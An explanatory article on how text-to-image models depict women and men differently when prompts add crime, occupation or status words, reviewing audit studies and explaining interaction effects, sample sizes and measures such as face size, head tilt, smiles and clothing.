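# How crime, occupation and status words change the way image generators depict women and men

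## How one added word can change a generated picture

A text-to-image model is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. The first realistic ones open to the public appeared in 2022, and by November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A prompt specifies a few things about the picture, and the model fills in the rest. For example, the prompts "a woman", "a man", "a woman convicted of theft" and "a man convicted of theft" all leave much of the picture to the model.

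None of the four mentions posture, clothing or framing (camera distance, angle, crop, background and photographic genre), but a picture of a person has to include some choice about each. The words "convicted of theft" narrow these choices very little, because a conviction is a legal fact about someone's past, and a person who has one may look like anybody else. A model could show the woman in handcuffs and a low-cut top and the man in a hooded jacket under a street lamp, or it could give both of them the same grey sweatshirt. Researchers have to count pictures to find out how often each happens.

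In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) call such prompts visually under-specified because the model must "fill in the blanks" with what it learned from its training images. In principle, a model could keep the picture vague, for example by showing a figure who faces away from the camera, but this was rare in the images they generated in October 2022. At least one of their three annotators found no visual cue to gender in 6% of the Midjourney images, 6% of the Stable Diffusion images and none of the DALL-E 2 images. However, the prompts asked for a portrait, which makes a visible face more likely.

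### From words to pixels

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), describes three parts that most current text-to-image models share. A text encoder turns the prompt into long lists of numbers. A second network uses those numbers to shape an image in a compressed form, and a decoder expands the result into pixels.

Developers of image models usually take a network already trained on enormous amounts of internet text and captions and use it unchanged as the encoder. The encoder gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts in that material. Smith and colleagues give the example of an encoder that associates "doctor" mainly with men, which biases the picture before the model starts generating it. The associations of "convicted" could affect the picture in the same way.

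The second network works by removing noise. During training, developers take a compressed image z₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The weights α_t and σ_t set how much image and noise the mixture contains at step t. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture, the step number and the encoded caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats. The encoded prompt steers every prediction through mechanisms called attention and guidance. Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run, so any claim about what a model does with "a woman convicted of theft" has to be about the share of many images that show a given feature.

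Details that the prompt leaves open become fixed at different points during generation. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the image network's internal activity partway through. They ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 steps and read its activity at steps 6, 13 and 21. For unspecified details, answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little after step 6, while answers about clothing, hair and colour got much better as the noise cleared. If other models behave alike, a crime word could fix the camera's position before the clothes. This is only a guess, because Yamamoto and colleagues tested a single model, and they point out that a wrong answer at step 6 may mean only that the language model missed information that was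 already there.

A stereotype can therefore enter when the model encodes the words or when it generates the picture. *FairFlow* (2026) makes the same distinction between a "text side", where the encoder places certain occupations close to certain groups, and a "visual side", where the image network itself tends to produce the versions most common in its training data. Both can happen when the user types an ordinary prompt with no ill intent.

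In many products, a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first rewrites the user's short prompt into a longer one, and the image model works from the longer text. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026), a report on the image model of the same name, calls this standard practice. The team's general instructions to the rewriter include a worked example that begins with "A woman standing on a street." In the rewritten version, she is young and alone, with long dark hair and a candid expression, and wears a beige trench coat over a white dress in a scene that looks like cinema photography. All of these details are added before the image model receives the prompt. There is no matching example of a man on a street, so we can't tell whether the rewriter would treat him the same way. The closest comparison is "A family portrait.", where the mother wears a floral dress and smiles gently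 while the father, in a navy shirt, rests a hand on his son's shoulder. The team's separate instructions for one benchmark forbid the rewriter to beautify, sexualise or stereotype people in realistic scenes, but the general instructions have no such rule.

OpenAI's products also revise prompts automatically, and developers can read the revised text, according to *Image generation*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation. When the company launched its Images 2.0 model in April 2026, it declined to say whether the system generates pictures by removing noise, by building them piece by piece in sequence, or by combining the two, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported. Outsiders can still vary the prompt and compare the pictures, but they can't attribute a difference to the image model alone, because the automatic prompt revision may have contributed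 to it.

### Who appears and how they appear

Researchers distinguish between two kinds of bias in generated pictures. Representational bias concerns who appears, and can be measured by requesting "a surgeon" many times and counting the women. Presentational bias concerns how people of different groups are shown, through their clothing, posture, expression or distance from the camera. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), an early audit that used both terms, covered 15,300 DALL-E 2 images of 153 occupations. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example by generating equal numbers of male and female surgeons but showing only the women smiling with lowered heads.

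Representation and presentation also need different benchmarks. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) compare representation with an equal split of women and men, and test presentation for significant differences between them. Other researchers compare the proportion of women with that in the real workforce or the training images, and the choice of baseline can change whether the images count as biased.

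Prompts that say "a woman" or "a man" already name the gender, so there is little left to learn from the share of women in the pictures. The remaining questions are mainly about how the person is presented, and about skews in traits the prompt leaves out, such as age and skin colour. Fewer studies deal with these. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers, of which 32 looked at gender and 23 of those at occupations. Most of the work measured bias by sorting the people in the pictures into demographic categories and comparing the totals. Such totals count perceived gender, the label that a coder or classifier assigns to a figure who has no identity of their own.

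The unrequested details have no agreed name. One candidate is "stereotype injection", meaning a model's addition of stereotyped details that the prompt didn't request. Smith and colleagues use "stereotyping bias" when a group is shown with particular clothing, facial expressions or posture that the prompt didn't mention. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses "attribute hallucination" and gives the example of a request for "a doctor" that keeps producing a man in a white coat. The word "injection" is awkward because Smith and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for a remedy, adding words like "female" to a neutral prompt. Stereotype injection is a by-product of ordinary training. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), by contrast, Naseh, Roh and colleagues planted bias deliberately, doctoring training data so that prompts with both "president" and "writing" mostly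 produced a bald president in a red tie.

### The four-cell comparison

Suppose a researcher runs the prompt "a woman convicted of theft" 100 times and finds revealing clothing in 30 of the pictures. (All figures in this example are invented.) To see whether the crime words made a difference, the researcher also needs pictures generated from "a woman" alone. If 30% of those show revealing clothing too, adding the conviction made no difference. If only 10% do, adding the crime words goes with a rise of 20 points. The same words might raise the figure just as much for men, so the researcher needs two more sets, "a man" and "a man convicted of theft", to check whether the model sexualises female offenders in particular.

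| Invented example: share of images with revealing clothing | No added words | "convicted of theft" | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a woman" | 10% | 30% | +20 points | 3 |
| "a man" | 2% | 6% | +4 points | 3 |

An interaction effect is the amount by which the added words change images of women differently from images of men. With p for the share of images that have the feature, the formula is:

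D = [p(woman, crime) − p(woman)] − [p(man, crime) − p(man)]

In the example, D = (30 − 10) − (6 − 2) = 16 percentage points. D is positive when the crime words raise the feature more in images of women, negative when they raise it more in images of men, and zero when they shift both by the same amount. The same four-cell comparison works for an occupation word such as "surgeon" or a status word such as "wealthy".

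A study of "convicted woman" alone has only one of the four numbers needed to measure D, however many pictures it collects. Adding only "convicted man" is not enough either. The results for those two prompts differ by 24 points, but 8 of those points already separate "a woman" from "a man" when the prompt doesn't mention a conviction.

The subtraction also reduces the need to agree on what a prompt implies. People may disagree about whether a prison uniform is a fair reading of "convicted of theft" or a stereotype. If the phrase makes the uniform more common by the same amount for women and men, the increase cancels out of D. D measures only the part of the change that depends on gender, which the word "convicted" gives no reason to expect.

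The answer depends on the scale used. In the example both rates tripled, so on a ratio scale the comparison is (30/10) ÷ (6/2) = 1, which means no interaction. Both calculations are correct. The difference of 16 points describes what people will see, since in every 100 pictures of each kind the crime words add revealing clothing to 20 women and 4 men. The ratio bears more on what the model has learned. A model that tripled the existing tendency for both women and men would produce exactly these figures without any special association between female offenders and revealing clothes, so D alone can't establish one. Many statistical packages work with odds instead (the share with the feature divided by the share without it), and on that scale the women's figure rises 3.9-fold and the men's 3.1-fold, a mild interaction. It is sensible to name the scale before counting and to publish all four shares.

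Groups are hard to compare on any scale when their rates are near zero or 100%. Weinmann and colleagues had planned to count smiling faces in pictures of women and of men. But every person DALL-E 3 generated was smiling, and almost nobody in the Midjourney pictures was, so a yes-or-no count could not show a difference between the genders. The researchers measured lip curvature instead.

Then there is chance. Each of the four shares is an estimate from a limited number of pictures, and D collects the error of all four. With n separately generated images per cell, the 95% margin is approximately

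1.96 × √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / n )

where p₁ to p₄ are the four shares. With the invented shares and 100 images per cell it comes to about 12 points. The result is then 16 points give or take 12, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 4 to 28. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Real studies often have fewer images per condition than the example. Weinmann and colleagues generated 64 images for each combination of platform, gender and date, which would give the example a margin of 15 points. Fraser and colleagues made 12 images per adjective, which would give a margin of 35 points, more than twice the effect in the example. For their main tests they pooled several adjectives, which narrows the margin considerably. Smith and colleagues complain that most audits of quality gaps between groups leave out uncertainty, which makes noise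 hard to tell from a systematic difference.

The ratio is even less certain. The men's starting rate in the example is based on only two pictures out of 100, so one picture more or less would change it by half. The 95% range for the ratio of ratios runs from roughly 0.2 to 5.5. "No interaction on the ratio scale" would therefore be a weak finding at this sample size, because the effect could still be much stronger on women or much stronger on men.

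These margins are valid only if the pictures are generated independently, and in some products they aren't. The Next Web reported that Images 2.0 can return up to eight pictures from one prompt with the same characters and objects throughout. 100 pictures made in such sets hold far less information than 100 separate runs. The margins also apply only to the exact wording tested. "A female thief" might give different numbers from "a woman convicted of theft", so a claim about crime words in general needs several phrasings, each with its own four cells.

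## Prompt experiments that vary gender alone

Measuring the effect of an added word requires knowing how a model's pictures of women and men differ without it. Weinmann and colleagues measured this difference in 1,344 portraits that they generated in March and April 2025 with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. On average, men's faces took up more of the picture, while women tilted their heads further and smiled more strongly. But only DALL·E 3 showed all three differences. Women's and men's faces were the same size in Stable Diffusion's portraits, and Midjourney's showed no reliable difference in head tilt.

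### Older research on poses and faces

These measures come from research on photographs and paintings. *Gender Display* (1976), by the sociologist Erving Goffman, uses the term "gender display" for the conventional behaviour through which people portray themselves as women or men. Goffman's *Gender Commercials* (1976), a companion piece in the same journal issue, sorts newspaper and magazine pictures, mostly advertisements, into themes. One theme is "canting", the tilting of the head or body. Goffman argued that canting lowers the head relative to other people in the picture, and indirectly relative to the viewer, so it can be read as accepting subordination. He also argued that a smile often reassures a possible opponent, so inferiors smile more than superiors, and that people who lower their heads withdraw their attention from the scene and depend on the goodwill of others.

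Goffman chose the pictures by hand to fit his themes, mostly without looking for ones in which women and men behaved alike, and he did not claim that they proved his argument. He warned that anyone with a large pile of pictures and "a small amount of perversity and wit" could illustrate almost anything. He suggested that readers check each picture by imagining the sexes switched. A researcher using an image generator can make that switch by changing one word of the prompt.

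The measure of face size dates from 1983, when Dane Archer and colleagues divided the height of the face by the height of the visible body. A picture that shows only the head scores 1, and a full-length figure scores roughly an eighth. Archer's team found higher scores for men than for women in photographs and paintings, and called the gap "face-ism". The gap matters partly because viewers tend to rate people with more prominent faces as more intelligent and assertive.

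*Smiling Women Pitching Down*, an audit of DALL·E 2, found similar signals. More women than men had smiling faces and heads pitched downward, particularly in occupations where women predominate. Pitch is the movement of a nod, so it differs from the canting in the 2025 portraits, which brings the ear towards the shoulder. Every prompt in the audit named an occupation, so there is no plain "woman" or "man" baseline.

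### How the researchers measured the portraits

Every prompt in the study by Weinmann and colleagues began with "color portrait photograph of a". To compare how women and men looked, the researchers ended the prompt with "woman" or "man" and made 128 images of each per platform, half of them four weeks after the other half. The resulting 768 images contained 770 faces because two DALL·E pictures showed two people each.

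The program OpenFace 2.0 located the landmarks of each face, such as the eyes and jaw line. The researchers used these to calculate facial prominence as the area of the face divided by the area of the whole image, so a score of .13 means that the face fills 13% of the picture. Unlike Archer's ratio of face to body, this score falls when there is more empty background around the figure. To check the new measure, the researchers measured 30 random images by hand and found a correlation of .87 with Archer's method, so the two share about three quarters of their variation. For head tilt, the program's figures in degrees had a correlation of .99 with the hand measurements.

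For smiles, lip curvature replaced the planned count of smiling faces. The researchers drew a triangle on each mouth, with A and B at the outer corners and C midway between the lips. The angle at A is

α = arccos( (AB² + AC² − BC²) / (2 × AB × AC) )

The angle at B is calculated the same way, and the average of the two angles is the lip curvature. It is zero when C lies on the line between the corners, and it grows as the corners rise above C. Corners that droop by the same amount would give the same angle, so lip curvature indicates the strength of a smile only in faces that are already smiling. The researchers applied it to all 258 faces from DALL·E and 249 of the 256 from Stable Diffusion, but left out Midjourney, where they had found only two smiles.

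The researchers switched to this measure after seeing the pictures, so preregistration doesn't fully protect the smile result. But they took the method from an earlier study of a century of American yearbook portraits rather than designing it around their own data.

The researchers also discarded and replaced 59 Midjourney images in which the face was missing or covered, or only one eye was visible. That is a large number compared with the 256 Midjourney portraits they kept. If Midjourney shows women turned away from the camera more often than men, or the reverse, the difference would not be visible in the remaining portraits.

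### The differences and where they disappear

Faces filled 13% of the image on average in the pictures of men and 10% in the pictures of women. The standardised difference, d, was 0.66, so the gap was about two thirds of the typical spread within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, the man's face would fill more of its image in about 68 of 100 random pairs of a man and a woman, compared with 50 if there were no difference. The average tilt was 7.71 degrees for women and 5.58 for men, a smaller gap (d = 0.35). Lip curvature averaged 16.60 degrees for smiling women and 14.02 for smiling men. The spreads that the researchers report give a d of about 0.8, the largest of the three.

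The table breaks the results down by platform. The percentages estimate how much of the variation gender explains.

| Difference | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger faces for men | Yes (11%) | Yes (7%) | None |
| More head tilt for women | Yes (12%) | Not significant | Small (1%) |
| Stronger smiles for women | Yes | Too few smiles to compare | Yes |

Weinmann and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion showed no face-size gap because of how it handled the word "portrait". It seems to have produced a narrow range of views, while the other two platforms mixed classical portraits with views that showed more of the body. A model that always crops at about the same place has little room to crop women and men differently. If this explanation is right, the gap could appear in Stable Diffusion with a prompt that doesn't specify the distance, such as "a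 photograph of a woman".

Platform explained about 41% of the variation in head tilt, while the gender in the prompt explained only about 3%, based on an overall d of 0.35. The pooled gender gap of 2.1 degrees averages a clear difference in DALL·E, a slight one in Stable Diffusion and no dependable one in Midjourney. Any later test of crime words therefore needs a separate baseline for each model. If convicted women tilted their heads two degrees further than convicted men, the gap would be nothing new against the pooled baseline, but in Midjourney it could be an effect of the conviction.

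The baseline also depends on the rest of the prompt. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) covers pictures of people in various occupations from DALL·E 3 and another generator, Ideogram. In the DALL·E 3 pictures, 66.7% of the women and 27.6% of the men smiled. In the Ideogram pictures, 74.5% of the women and 33.3% of the men did. These gaps of about 40 points contrast with the other study, where every DALL·E 3 portrait had a smile and counting smiles therefore showed no gender difference. Some of the gap may come from the jobs, since the women and men in these pictures need not have had the same ones.

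Because Weinmann and colleagues asked for portraits, their measurements don't cover clothing, setting or body posture, and other experiments are needed to show how clothes vary with occupation. The people in the portraits were also fairly uniform. People of colour were scarce under almost every prompt, and only Midjourney showed some range of body types. The gender gaps could be different among older, heavier or darker-skinned people, whom the prompts didn't request and the models rarely generated.

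### What "competent" changed

The other 576 images came from the prompts "person", "warm person" and "competent person", which left gender open. Women made up 73% of the people generated for "person", although the researchers had expected mostly men. The companies may have corrected for earlier complaints about missing women, or the models may associate the colour portraits requested in the prompt more with women. Adding "warm" barely changed the share of women (71%), perhaps because a model can interpret the word as describing warm clothing, such as a woolly hat.

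When "competent" was added to the prompt, women went from a majority of the images to 23%. In Stable Diffusion, the number of women fell from 56 of 64 images to none, although a result of zero out of 64 is still compatible with a true share of up to about 5%. DALL·E went from 31 women to 18. Midjourney went from 54 to 27, which is half as many but not significantly different from an even split of the 64 images.

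Across the three platforms combined, the odds of an image showing a man were 9.03 times as high with "competent person" as with "person". "Person" produced 51 men and 141 women (odds of 0.36), while "competent person" produced 147 men and 45 women (odds of 3.27). The share of men rose from 27% to 77%, a little less than threefold, so the odds ratio of 9.03 does not mean there were nine times as many men.

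These results concern only who appears in the images. Weinmann and colleagues did not use the prompts "a competent woman" and "a competent man", so we can't tell from their data whether the adjective would have made women's heads less tilted or brought the camera closer to their faces.

An earlier study did test all four combinations of gender and adjective, though with search engines instead of image generators. In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) searched for images of "woman", "man", "intelligent woman" and "intelligent man" on Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex in March 2021, and measured the results with Archer's ratio of face to body. On Bing, the women's ratio was .077 below the men's in the plain searches and .107 below with "intelligent". On Google, a gap of .026 in the plain searches disappeared when "intelligent" was added. On Baidu, the adjective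 raised the women's ratio by .070 relative to the men's. On Yandex, the women's ratio was higher than the men's in both cases, but the adjective reduced the difference from .049 to .026.

The same word therefore changed the pictures differently by gender on every search engine, but in opposite directions on different engines. Ulloa and colleagues report all four changes as statistically significant. They probably overstate the significance of the smaller ones, because the analysis could count one photograph several times if it turned up in different locations or browsers. The gendered searches supplied more than 14,000 observations, while the whole study had only about 4,000 distinct images with a face. Still, the mixed directions are a good reason not to guess what "intelligent" or "competent" would do to women's portraits in an image generator.

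### Subordination or portrait convention

Weinmann and colleagues conclude from the smiles and tilted heads that women "continue to be displayed in a low-dominance way". They rely on earlier experiments in which people judged unsmiling faces as more dominant, and on Goffman's account of canting. But the models may simply be reproducing the habits of portrait photographers, which may have little to do with rank.

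Practically all the men from DALL·E and Stable Diffusion smile, and practically none of the women from Midjourney do, which fits poorly with a direct reading of smiles as deference. It seems more likely that each platform has a house style for portraits, and that women smile somewhat harder than men where that style includes smiling. The researchers mention a 2003 review by LaFrance, Hecht and Paluck, which found a larger gender difference in smiling when women knew that someone was watching. People sitting for portraits know this too, which could explain how the difference got into the training images, but not why being watched should affect women more.

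Ulloa and colleagues cite evidence that face-ism, a gender bias in how large faces appear in images, may be stronger in more gender-equal societies. If face-ism simply expressed women's lower status, one would expect the opposite.

*Head canting in paintings* (Costa, Menzani and Ricci Bitti, 2001) examined head tilt in 1,498 figures by 11 painters from the fourteenth to the twentieth century. Weinmann and colleagues compare the gender gap in head tilt in DALL·E's portraits to the one in those paintings. A model could have picked up the tilt from this artistic tradition without associating women with low rank. However, the tradition may itself reflect women's lower status, since women had fewer rights than men for most of those centuries.

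Some habits of posing seem to come and go with artistic fashion. *Differences over time in head orientation in European portrait paintings* reports a strong tendency before 1600 to show the left side of the sitter's face, which disappeared in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and partly returned later. This is only an analogy, because it concerns the turn of the head and not its tilt. In a caption to a set of portraits, Goffman similarly suggested that the contrast between past and current portraits might reflect a change in "conventions of expression within the picture format" more than a change in society.

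His own theory is also harder to apply to a single portrait than to an advertisement with several people. He noticed that women in "feminine" poses were often beside another woman, and concluded that the pictures had two roles, which people of either sex could fill. In a generated portrait of one woman, the only person her head can be lower than is the viewer.

The two explanations can both be true. Asking women to tilt their heads further than men is a convention, and it may have lasted because people liked to see women look deferential. To learn what the tilt means to viewers, an experimenter would have to rotate the same generated face by a few degrees and ask them how dominant the person looks, since measuring more pictures can't show this. Many viewers might not notice a difference as small as the pooled gap of 2.1 degrees.

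## Prompt experiments with occupation and status words

Researchers have tested job titles more than any other added words. An early study, *DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2022), has the design closest to the four-cell comparison. It combined "a man", "a woman" and "a person" with 83 professions, in prompts such as "a woman who works as a plumber". It also included the three gender phrases without a job, for a total of 252 prompts. The study generated nine pictures per prompt with each of three models, minDALL-E, Karlo and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which are all now several generations old.

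### Suits, skirts and uniforms

In a 2023 revision, Cho and colleagues added a test of how the workers were dressed. They gave each picture to BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, and asked whether the person was wearing each of 15 items, such as a suit or a skirt. BLIP-2's answers agreed with a human expert's 91.71% of the time. The table gives the women's rate minus the men's, averaged over the jobs, in percentage points.

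| Item | minDALL-E | Karlo | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | −27 | −11 | −16 |
| Tie | −21 | −18 | −20 |
| Jacket | −18 | −15 | −19 |
| Uniform | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| Skirt | +10 | +5 | +7 |
| Dress | +11 | +4 | +6 |

In Stable Diffusion's pictures, for example, 35% of the men and 19% of the women wore suits. The first three rows overlap, because a man in a business suit may count towards all of them. The skirt gaps are close to BLIP-2's overall error rate of 8%. But BLIP-2 found practically no skirts on men, so it can't have been reporting them at random, though a feminine appearance may have made it more likely to report one.

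Naming the gender in the prompt seems to have made the clothes more gendered. With prompts of the form "a person who works as...", BLIP-2 classified about 71% of the people Stable Diffusion generated as male. If the people in these images had dressed like the men and women in the images from gendered prompts, about 30% would have worn suits, but only 21% did. The same calculation gives a shortfall for suits, ties and jackets in all three models. It is rough because it ignores which jobs the models depicted with men, but it suggests that results for "a lawyer" may not carry over to "a male lawyer".

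### The GEP metric

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) drew up the list of 15 items for their gender presentation differences (GEP) metric in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*. They generated five pictures per prompt, showing "a woman" or "a man" in 16 everyday scenes such as "sitting at a table" and "riding a bike". The prompt states the gender, so nobody has to guess it from the picture.

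Three paid annotators then checked each picture for each item, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For each item j, the researchers subtracted the share of men's pictures that showed it from the share of women's pictures:

v_j = f_j(woman) − f_j(man)

The 15 differences together form the GEP vector. To get a single score, the researchers dropped the minus signs and took the average:

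GEP = (|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v₁₅|) / 15

Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.07, so its women and men differed by an average of 7 percentage points per item. DALL-E 2 scored 0.05 and CogView2 scored 0.02. The score doesn't show which gender was depicted with an item more often. DALL-E 2 put women in jeans more often than men and Stable Diffusion did the opposite, but each difference raised that model's score.

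A model can also score low because its pictures are bad. Annotators found the average item in only 6% of CogView2's images, so the rates for women and men could not differ much. And because the score ignores the sign of each difference, random differences add up instead of cancelling. With 80 pictures per gender, if every item appeared in 6% of them regardless of gender, chance alone would give a score of about 0.03, so CogView2's 0.02 is no evidence of any difference.

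In a second round, Zhang and colleagues put the clothes into the prompt, as in "A man in boots standing on a skateboard." The scores rose to 0.18 for CogView2, 0.12 for DALL-E 2 and 0.14 for Stable Diffusion. All three models failed to associate dresses with men, and CogView2 and Stable Diffusion struggled to put women in ties. Together, the two rounds compare pictures of men and women with and without clothing words in the prompt. The phrase "in a tie" changed pictures of men more than pictures of women, which is an interaction effect.

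Paying annotators for every new model is expensive, so the researchers also built an automatic version. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, which are similar when a picture and a sentence match. For each item, they trained a simple classifier on sentences alone, 48 that mentioned the item and 48 that didn't, and then ran it on the CLIP numbers of the generated pictures. The classifier's average probability replaced the annotators' count.

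The automatic scores ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators' scores in both rounds. Agreement on single items was weaker. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.50 to 0.64 in the first round and from 0.23 to 0.73 in the second. The classifier orders roughly 82 of 100 pairs of items as people do at a tau of 0.64 and about 62 at 0.23, compared with 50 for guessing. The automatic GEP is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether one item, such as the uniform, appears more often on women.

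Automatic detectors can also mistake gender for clothing. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP's matching scores without the classifiers, women and men in jeans got different scores. The difference was about a third of the difference between people with and without jeans, and the classifiers cut it to about an eighth.

Zhang and colleagues tried the metric on one occupation. They had Stable Diffusion make 20 pictures each of "a lawyer", "a female lawyer" and "a male lawyer", and compared suits, shirts, ties and glasses. By the annotators' counts, the distance from the unspecified lawyers was 0.35 for female lawyers and 0.13 for male lawyers, mainly because the women wore fewer ties and glasses. This result does not separate the gender of the lawyers from the way they are depicted. If most of the unspecified lawyers were men, they would resemble the male lawyers for that reason alone.

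Both clothing tests are now out of date, and none of the newer studies described below repeats them by pairing every job with both genders and counting clothes. Newer models may not dress women and men more alike. Progress has been uneven, at least in who appears in the images. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) found that gender bias across 20 occupations grew from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion XL, then partly receded in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

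### When the uniform is a correct reading

In DALL-Eval's test of 83 jobs, Stable Diffusion showed 37% of the women and 36% of the men in uniform, so the job words seem to have had the same effect on both genders. But the same jobs produced far more suits on men than on women. A police officer in uniform or an executive in a suit is arguably what the user asked for, but depicting the job correctly can't explain the gender difference in suits.

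The suit gap may also exist when the prompt names no job, though. If Stable Diffusion puts "a man" in a suit 16 points more often than "a woman", the interaction effect D is zero. Cho and colleagues generated pictures that could test this, but only nine for each of these two prompts per model. If the suit rates without a job were similar to those with one, the margin of error on D would be roughly 40 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 180 pictures of each gender generated without a job in the prompt.

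A crude comparison of the two studies shows no sign that job words widen the clothing gap in general. Averaged over all 15 items, the gap between women and men was 0.06 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when prompts named jobs. In version 1.5, without jobs, the GEP score was 0.07. However, the studies differed in scenes and detection methods as well as model version, and a wider gap for lawyers could be offset in the average by a narrower one for paramedics.

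Real women and men in the same job may also dress differently. Zhang and colleagues call their results "differences" rather than "bias" because they don't assume that every item should be equally common among women and men. They had no data on what people actually wear, so they couldn't tell whether the models exaggerated real differences. Their list also leaves out exposure and pose, so it can't be used to detect sexualised depictions of workers.

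A uniform is harder to justify as a correct interpretation of the prompt when the setting is unrelated to the job. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested how setting affects the way workers are shown, using 92 occupations and 66,240 pictures from four models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. They prompted for each worker with no setting, in a setting that suited the job, and in one that didn't. Characteristic clothes and tools were common in all three conditions, so a model may show a doctor in hospital clothes even when the prompt specifies a setting outside the hospital.

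Scene composition and camera framing changed most with the setting. A prompt for "a woman who works as a surgeon" may therefore produce a wider shot than one for "a woman" because the image may include an operating theatre. Comparing this change with the change for men helps to remove the effect of the setting. Kolli and colleagues did not vary gender in their main prompts, so their results can't show whether the white coat is more strongly associated with women or with men.

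### Smiles and grey hair at work

*The Digital Mirror* measures both who appears in images from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram and how they are depicted. The researchers generated the images in March and April 2024 from prompts that named only an occupation, and kept the 602 that showed a usable face. They then used thematic coding, noting recurring features across all the images and grouping them into themes, starting with codes for gender, expression, gaze, signs of ageing, and clothing and accessories.

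The researchers then dropped gaze from the analysis because they saw no evident difference between women and men, and they made similar cuts to the clothing codes. The remaining themes were partly chosen because they showed a difference, so the study is a poor guide to how many features vary with gender. Its counts for those themes are still informative.

Across all jobs, women were shown smiling more often than men, by about 40 percentage points. In jobs where most real workers are women, 82% of Ideogram's women and 50% of its men smiled, compared with 72% and 40% for DALL·E 3. The gap in these jobs was about 32 points for both generators, which suggests that the mix of jobs explains only a small part of the overall gap. However, this comparison covers a broad group of jobs rather than a single job, and it includes only 26 of Ideogram's men.

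The men also showed signs of age more often than the women. Ideogram gave wrinkles or grey hair to 45% of the men and 19% of the women, and DALL·E 3 gave them to 22% of the men and one of the 39 women. The study didn't include pictures from the same prompts with just "a woman" or "a man" in place of the job title, so it can't show whether job titles caused these gaps.

### "Corporate", "beautiful" and other portrait words

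Words about status or style can change who appears in the picture. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) used six models that anyone can download to generate portraits of cardiologists, hospital directors, nurses, paramedics and surgeons. They left the portrait undescribed or called it "corporate", "neutral", "aesthetic" or "beautiful", and made 100 pictures for each combination of model, occupation and wording, 15,000 in total. They then classified the people as men or women by eye.

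All 3,000 generated nurses were women, whatever the wording of the prompt. In other jobs, changing the wording sometimes moved the share of men from about 20% to about 80%. Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" favours men and "beautiful" favours women, but their detailed counts support only the claim about "beautiful". Across the 24 combinations of model and job that remain when nurses are left out, asking for a "beautiful" portrait rather than just a portrait lowered the share of men in 18 and never raised it. Asking for a "corporate" portrait raised it in 7, lowered it in 10 and made no difference in 7.

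| Share of men | Undescribed portrait | "beautiful" | "corporate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, surgeons | 17% | 5% | 67% |
| Stable Diffusion XL, paramedics | 82% | 20% | 72% |
| HiDream, hospital directors | 72% | 15% | 25% |

The claim about "corporate" rests mainly on the results from FLUX.1. In HiDream, adding the word changed the directors from a large majority of men to a large majority of women. The study's widest reported swing is for paramedics in Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 21% to 94% men. The 94% figure is doubtful because the table lists 94 men and 16 women among 100 pictures.

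Vandewiele and colleagues did not measure clothing, pose or framing, but they note that the models gave people pronounced sex characteristics and that they saw no androgynous figures in the set.

### Bosses and assistants in one picture

*The Digital Mirror* compared academic ranks by adding "professor" or "student" to 11 fields. Women made up 30% of the professors and 55% of the students in Ideogram's images. Rank made no difference in DALL·E 3, which showed one woman among 43 professors and one among 43 students. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reports a contrast similar to Ideogram's between professors and teachers, whom the models mostly showed as women.

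Wan and Chang (2024), in *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of two people, one on the left and one on the right, such as a CEO and an assistant, and compared the results with pictures of each person alone. One set of prompts paired 20 occupations stereotyped as male with 20 stereotyped as female. The other paired powerful and subordinate roles in the same line of work, such as an accounting manager and an accounting assistant.

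Paid annotators judged whether each figure looked masculine or feminine. A figure that fitted the stereotype counted as +1 and one that didn't as −1. The stereotype score is the average multiplied by 100, so zero means an even split. For powerful and subordinate roles, the score rose from 4.62 for people alone to 18.98 for pairs. For occupations, it rose from 10.00 to 47.38.

The averages hide what changed. Converting the separate scores into percentages gives this:

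| Figures that fit the stereotype | Alone | In a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful roles shown as men | 36% | 60% |
| Subordinate roles shown as women | 69% | 59% |
| Male-stereotyped jobs shown as men | 35% | 75% |
| Female-stereotyped jobs shown as women | 75% | 73% |

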